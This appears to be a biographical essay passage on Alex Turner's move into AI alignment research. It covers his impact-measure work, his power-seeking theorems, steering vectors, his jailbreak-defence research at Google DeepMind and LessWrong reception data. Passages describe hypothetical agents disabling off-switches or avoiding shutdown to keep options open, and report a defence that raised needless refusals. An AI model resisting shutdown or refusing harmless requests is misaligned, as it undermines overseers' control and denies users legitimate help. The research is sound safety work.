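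Working on a project partly addresses Turner's worry about "concept-shaped holes", because it exposes many gaps that a reader would miss. It won't expose all of them, since a project can succeed without anybody noticing that another field offered a better approach. A mentor can help with that, and finding one is a large part of the current advice. Newcomers can also explain a technique to a language model and ask for criticism, preferably presenting the explanation as somebody else's so that the model is less likely to flatter them. A good model would very probably have caught the mistake in Turner's formula for inverse functions at once.

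How much mathematics a person needs depends on the job. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that deep learning relies heavily on calculus and linear algebra, but that learning the mathematics is "generally much less important than programming and basic, practical ML" (machine learning). Theoretical researchers need much more mathematics, since many of them spend their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. There are fewer theoretical jobs, and the people who hold them commonly have a doctorate in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

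80,000 Hours partly agrees with Turner's method. It considers the exercises the most useful part of a mathematics textbook and passes on a recommendation for the same book by Axler. But it advises finding out what a particular role requires before spending hundreds of hours on study, and warns that many people find independent study hard. It suggests that would-be theorists spend perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic, then the same amount of time trying to produce new ideas about it. Turner did a much shorter version of the second step when he spent twenty minutes on side effects.

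*How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends treating a degree as the "second-class option" and starting with an AI safety fellowship if one is available. The best-known fellowships are very hard to get into, so applicants should expect rejections and keep trying. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* recommends keeping a research log detailed enough to make sense months later, and working on problems slightly beyond one's current ability.

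The shift towards practice was well under way by 2023, when Richard Ngo published *AGI safety career advice*. Ngo observed that people from physics and mathematics often think they must master the theory before they begin. He thought that first-year undergraduate mathematics was enough to start deep learning research, and that coding was a much more important prerequisite. Five years earlier, Turner had asked a deep learning professor whether he needed real analysis to make progress on fundamental issues in the field, and the professor gave a definite yes. The answers differ partly because Ngo was talking about what a person needs to begin, while Turner had asked about fundamental issues. Ngo too thought that theoretical work on alignment seemed to require "exceptional mathematical skills".

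### Learning mathematics when AI can prove theorems

AI systems can now do much of what Turner was training himself to do. Etingof and Gerovitch, in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), report that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They argue that mathematicians should stop competing to produce theorems and focus on understanding, judgement and communication. Collas, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Dan Abramson made a related case to schoolteachers, describing the search for knowledge as a human skill (*If AI solved one of maths’ hardest problems, why study maths?*, Tes, 2026).

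All of them have a stake in people continuing to study mathematics. None of these arguments is about alignment, but they bear on Turner's two reasons for studying. His point about unnoticed gaps is weaker now, because a student can describe a problem to a model and ask which branches of mathematics might help. His point about rigour holds up better. A model may prove a theorem about safe agents correctly, but somebody still has to judge whether the theorem's definitions describe the systems people are worried about.

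That judgement may depend on more than mathematics. In the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, one commenter suggests that people who take alignment for a mathematical problem will find it more philosophical and conceptual. If so, making proofs easier to produce will speed up only part of the work. There was also a complaint in May 2026 that almost nobody was building the tools to turn large amounts of computing power into mathematics useful for safety.

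It has also become harder for self-taught students to show what they know. Turner marked his progress by publishing proofs he had found without help, and in 2018 a reader could take them as fair evidence of his ability. A polished proof is much weaker evidence now that a model can write one. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work when they judge mathematicians. A student working alone from textbooks has few chances to do any of these.

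## The results of the switch, the 2018 Review and the essay's influence

Turner found the funding he had worried about, at least for the summer. In September 2018 he published *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which he moved on from whitelist learning to a method he called attainable utility preservation. At the end of the post, he thanked CHAI for hiring him and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, for funding him. He also thanked "my academic advisor, Prasad Tadepalli", who was almost certainly the new advisor he leaves unnamed in the essay.

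### From side effects to power

Under whitelist learning, an agent's penalty depends on which objects have changed. Under attainable utility preservation, it depends on how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve a range of goals. The designer gives the agent its real task and a set of other goals, which need not have anything to do with what people want. For each of these goals, the agent compares how well it could do after acting with how well it could do after doing nothing, and the penalty grows with the total difference:

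penalty(a) ∝ Σ |Q(goal, a) − Q(goal, nothing)|

Here Q is the best score the agent expects it could reach on a goal. Making one paperclip incurs a small penalty because it barely affects what else the agent could do. The penalty for turning the planet into paperclips is huge, since that uses up the energy and materials that almost every other goal requires. Gains in ability count as much as losses, so an agent that expects people to switch it off incurs a large penalty for disabling the switch, which would let it pursue many goals that were about to be out of reach.

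Turner tried the method on seven small grid worlds and considered how whitelisting, his earlier proposal, would have done on them. He thought that without configuration, whitelisting would pass only the one with a vase. Even with a well-chosen list, he expected it to fail in the world where the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner and the one where the agent can gain by disabling its off-switch.

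Turner hoped that some version of the method could eventually be safe for AGI. One commenter doubted that an agent using it could do anything useful, and pointed out that a fixed penalty slightly larger than any possible reward would satisfy nearly all the requirements Turner had listed. An agent under that penalty would be safe because it would never have a reason to act. Another commenter worried that penalizing gains in ability would push the agent towards needlessly poor solutions.

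The work nonetheless brought Turner early recognition. According to Slepnev's *Announcement*, he won one of two $7,500 first prizes in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, which drew ten entries. The other went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the *Embedded Agency* series.

Turner already suspected in 2018 that the choice of extra goals hardly mattered, because power is useful for nearly all of them. He developed the idea in *Reframing Impact*, a series he finished in February 2020. He summarizes the method there as giving an agent a task and adding "but don't gain power". He also conjectures that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power would help them achieve those goals.

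In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Tadepalli and their co-authors proved that, in many environments, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent's first move leads either to being shut down or to a junction from which it can choose any of three other final states, and only the reward in its final state counts. Four different reward values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on one of the three states beyond the junction. Three quarters of these goals therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown, whatever the four values are. The theorems extend this counting argument to larger environments with suitable symmetries.

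This gives instrumental convergence stronger support than intuition does, but it doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. Designers don't pick reward functions at random from all the possible ones, and training seldom produces a system that behaves optimally for any of them.

### Turner's verdicts in 2022

By the end of his doctorate in 2022, Turner had two "spotlight" papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that gives the label to a small share of the papers it accepts. He was about to start a postdoctoral position at CHAI, the group where he had interned four years earlier. In the essay he had agonized over whether he could change fields without wrecking his career, and he clearly had done so.

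In the retrospective he published that year, TurnTrout is proud that he was willing to risk expulsion for the internship and to look for a new advisor, "funding be damned". That sounds more reckless than the essay, in which he calls the decision "calculated" and describes weeks of precautions. Perhaps he had mostly decided before he weighed the options, and used the methods mainly to check a choice he already wanted to make. Or he may have told the story more boldly after four years.

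He is more critical of the research that followed. He thinks he stayed with impact measures and power-seeking far too long, though he still considers some of the results cool. Proving theorems on a well-defined problem felt good, and it let him put off forming the picture of the whole alignment problem that Daniel Filan had suggested. He is still proud of making instrumental convergence, which was a mystery to him in 2019, formally understandable. But he calls attainable utility preservation, the method he had once hoped to make safe for AGI, "pointless" for aligning AGI.

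These verdicts are compatible, because Turner could have been right to enter the field and wrong about what to do once he was in it. The essay's methods helped much more with the first decision than the second. For instance, a pre-mortem on changing advisors would not have helped him decide when to drop a research topic three years later.

Another mistake on his list is more at odds with the essay. In 2018 he had defended his right to disagree with experts, and had acted on it against his own advisor. Yet by his account, until the spring of 2022 he read the alignment community "through a status lens". When a respected person's comment confused him, he assumed he had misread it. He agreed in principle that people should think for themselves, but he didn't let himself think that a high-status person's claim was obviously wrong. He seems to have found it easier to overrule one professor who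 thought little of alignment than to doubt the people whose field he had just joined.

Insecurity about his credentials had a similar effect. He had set out to earn respect first, because other people's feedback was initially a better guide than his own taste, and he ended up worrying about upvotes and about being open to criticism. He noticed how far this had gone when the researcher Quintin Pope brought him a new approach to alignment. Pope started by asking why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves (stimulate their own brains' reward systems directly). If people can come to care about things other than their own reward signal, understanding how this happens might help in training AI. Turner thought the idea had about a 5% chance of being a reasonably short path to solving alignment. He decided that was enough to justify promoting it publicly, even though he would probably end up looking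 a little silly.

### Later research and departure from Google DeepMind

Turner and Pope developed that approach into shard theory, an account of how human values form. Turner also began mentoring newcomers in MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced ones. The MATS profile *Alex Turner* credits his group with introducing "steering vectors" and describes the technique as a staple of the field. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it runs, which shifts the model's behaviour without retraining. Turner had proved theorems for his doctorate, but this work was experimental. He and his collaborators first worked with a small network that solved mazes and later steered the language models GPT-2-XL and Llama 2.

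Turner then became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where his projects included making the company's Gemini models resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In November 2025, Turner (2025) reported on a method that trains a model to answer a manipulated prompt as it would answer the plain version. It cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A second method, which works on the model's internal activations, stopped fewer attacks but hardly increased needless refusals.

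Turner has since left Google DeepMind. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he objects to a deal that Google signed and to the silence of colleagues who had signed a public pledge. In 2018, DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the signatories could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. He writes that he spent months testing the hope that somebody powerful would say no when things got bad enough. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles haven't changed. Turner replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons from Google's AI principles.

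Turner has now twice left a research position over a disagreement about AI and publicly explained why. In 2018 he said little against his old lab and still admired his advisor, but this time he names the people he thinks are in the wrong.

### The LessWrong 2018 Review

LessWrong held its first annual review, covering posts from 2018, from late 2019 to January 2020, when the essay was about a year and a half old. In *The Review Phase*, Pace asked users to consider which posts they were "most grateful for being published", regardless of how popular the posts had been at the time. The moderators wanted from the start to turn the best posts into a physical book, according to *The LessWrong 2018 Review*.

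Users wrote more than 2,000 posts in 2018. A post needed two nominations to advance, and 75 got them. Over the following weeks, 39 users wrote 120 reviews. Only users with at least 1,000 karma, the site's measure of reputation, could vote. Of the 430 who qualified, 59 voted, according to the *2018 Review* results.

The vote was quadratic. Each voter had 500 points. The first vote for or against a post took one point, and each further vote on that post took one point more than the last, so n votes took n(n + 1)/2 points in total. Ten votes on one post took 55 points, enough for a single vote on each of 55 posts. One user used 465 points to cast 30 votes against a post called *Realism about rationality*.

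Turner's essay was not among the 75. *Swimming Upstream* has no nominations or reviews on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Ben Pace, one of the organizers, listed about 30 more posts in *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review*, but the essay isn't among them. Pace later decided that alignment posts without lessons for human reasoning didn't need to go through the review, but that can't explain the omission of Turner's essay, which is mainly about how to make a decision.

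More than 96% of the year's posts also failed to qualify, so this is hardly a judgement that the essay was bad. It is stronger evidence about the essay's influence, because the organizers asked for testimony that would reveal it. Pace invited "personal experience reports" and quoted examples from people who said a post had changed how they thought or behaved, but nobody said that about Turner's essay. However, the people most likely to have followed his example were students new to the field, and many of them would have had little karma or reason to take part.

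One of Turner's posts did reach the ballot. *Towards a New Impact Measure* tied for 62nd place with 14 points, while *Embedded Agents* came first with 209. *Embedded Agents* opened the series that had shared first prize with Turner's work on the method proposed in his post. Users of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, ranked Turner's post only slightly higher, in a tie for 50th. The exact rank means little, since the organizers estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points could move a post about ten places, but the gap between 14 and 209 is far too large to be noise.

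In his own review of the post, TurnTrout (2018), Turner wrote that he had spent much of the previous year thinking about the mistakes he had made in explaining the idea, and that the post hadn't "communicated the key insights well". He said that revising it would probably turn it into a rehash of *Reframing Impact*. Another reviewer argued against including the post in a "best of" collection, and felt somewhat bad about doing so because Turner's own review was already negative. A third said that Turner's work had taken impact measures far beyond what they had thought possible, and had made them less confident in their own opinions about alignment.

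Turner was still defending the idea then and blamed the writing. Two years later he gave up on the idea as a route to aligning AGI. The post's low score looks better in hindsight than the prize, although the voters were judging how useful a piece of writing had been, and most of them probably couldn't have foreseen what Turner would conclude.

### Evidence of the essay's influence

The essay has 76 points and seven comments on LessWrong. The year's fifty highest-scoring posts on the site have well above that, from 126 to 304 points. The essay scored higher than most posts in the later part of *Reframing Impact*, though a general reader can follow a story about changing advisor more easily than a technical argument. The exception is a post on power-seeking by TurnTrout and Logan Riggs, which has 160 points. Points don't measure the number of readers. LessWrong had introduced strong votes two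 days before Turner posted the essay, and a few enthusiastic users with high karma can account for a good part of a score like this.

The comments on *Swimming Upstream* are friendly but give little evidence of its effects. The mathematician on the way to a MIRI internship had taken a few years to realize that there might be something better to do than prove theorems, and told Turner, "You are faster than me". Turner was writing for this sort of reader. But the internship was already arranged, so the comment is evidence that other people were making similar moves in 2018, not that the essay caused them.

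The essay's *Case Study* tag is even weaker evidence of influence. It shows that somebody thought the essay fitted the category, which also contains posts about a virus linked to obesity and about giving people money. The tag makes the essay a little easier to find, but it doesn't show whether any reader acted on the essay.

By comparison, more than 30 later posts and comments link to Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Some are his own, but they also include two annual surveys of alignment research, several issues of the *Alignment Newsletter* and reports on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. His study diary is known to have influenced at least one person, the self-taught student who began with set theory partly because Turner had. At MATS he has worked directly with people entering the field and published research with them. None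 of this should be credited to the essay, since somebody could learn about steering vectors from Turner without knowing that he had ever worked on molecules.

There is therefore little direct evidence that the essay influenced anyone. No later post or reading list stands out for sending newcomers to it, and no researcher is known to have changed field because of it. Some influence may have gone unnoticed. Turner invited readers in the same position to contact him, and a student who did so before confronting an advisor would have had good reasons to keep the exchange private. The essay could also have mattered a great deal to two or three people without attracting many votes or links. That possibility leaves the question open, but it applies equally to almost any sincere account of a career change.
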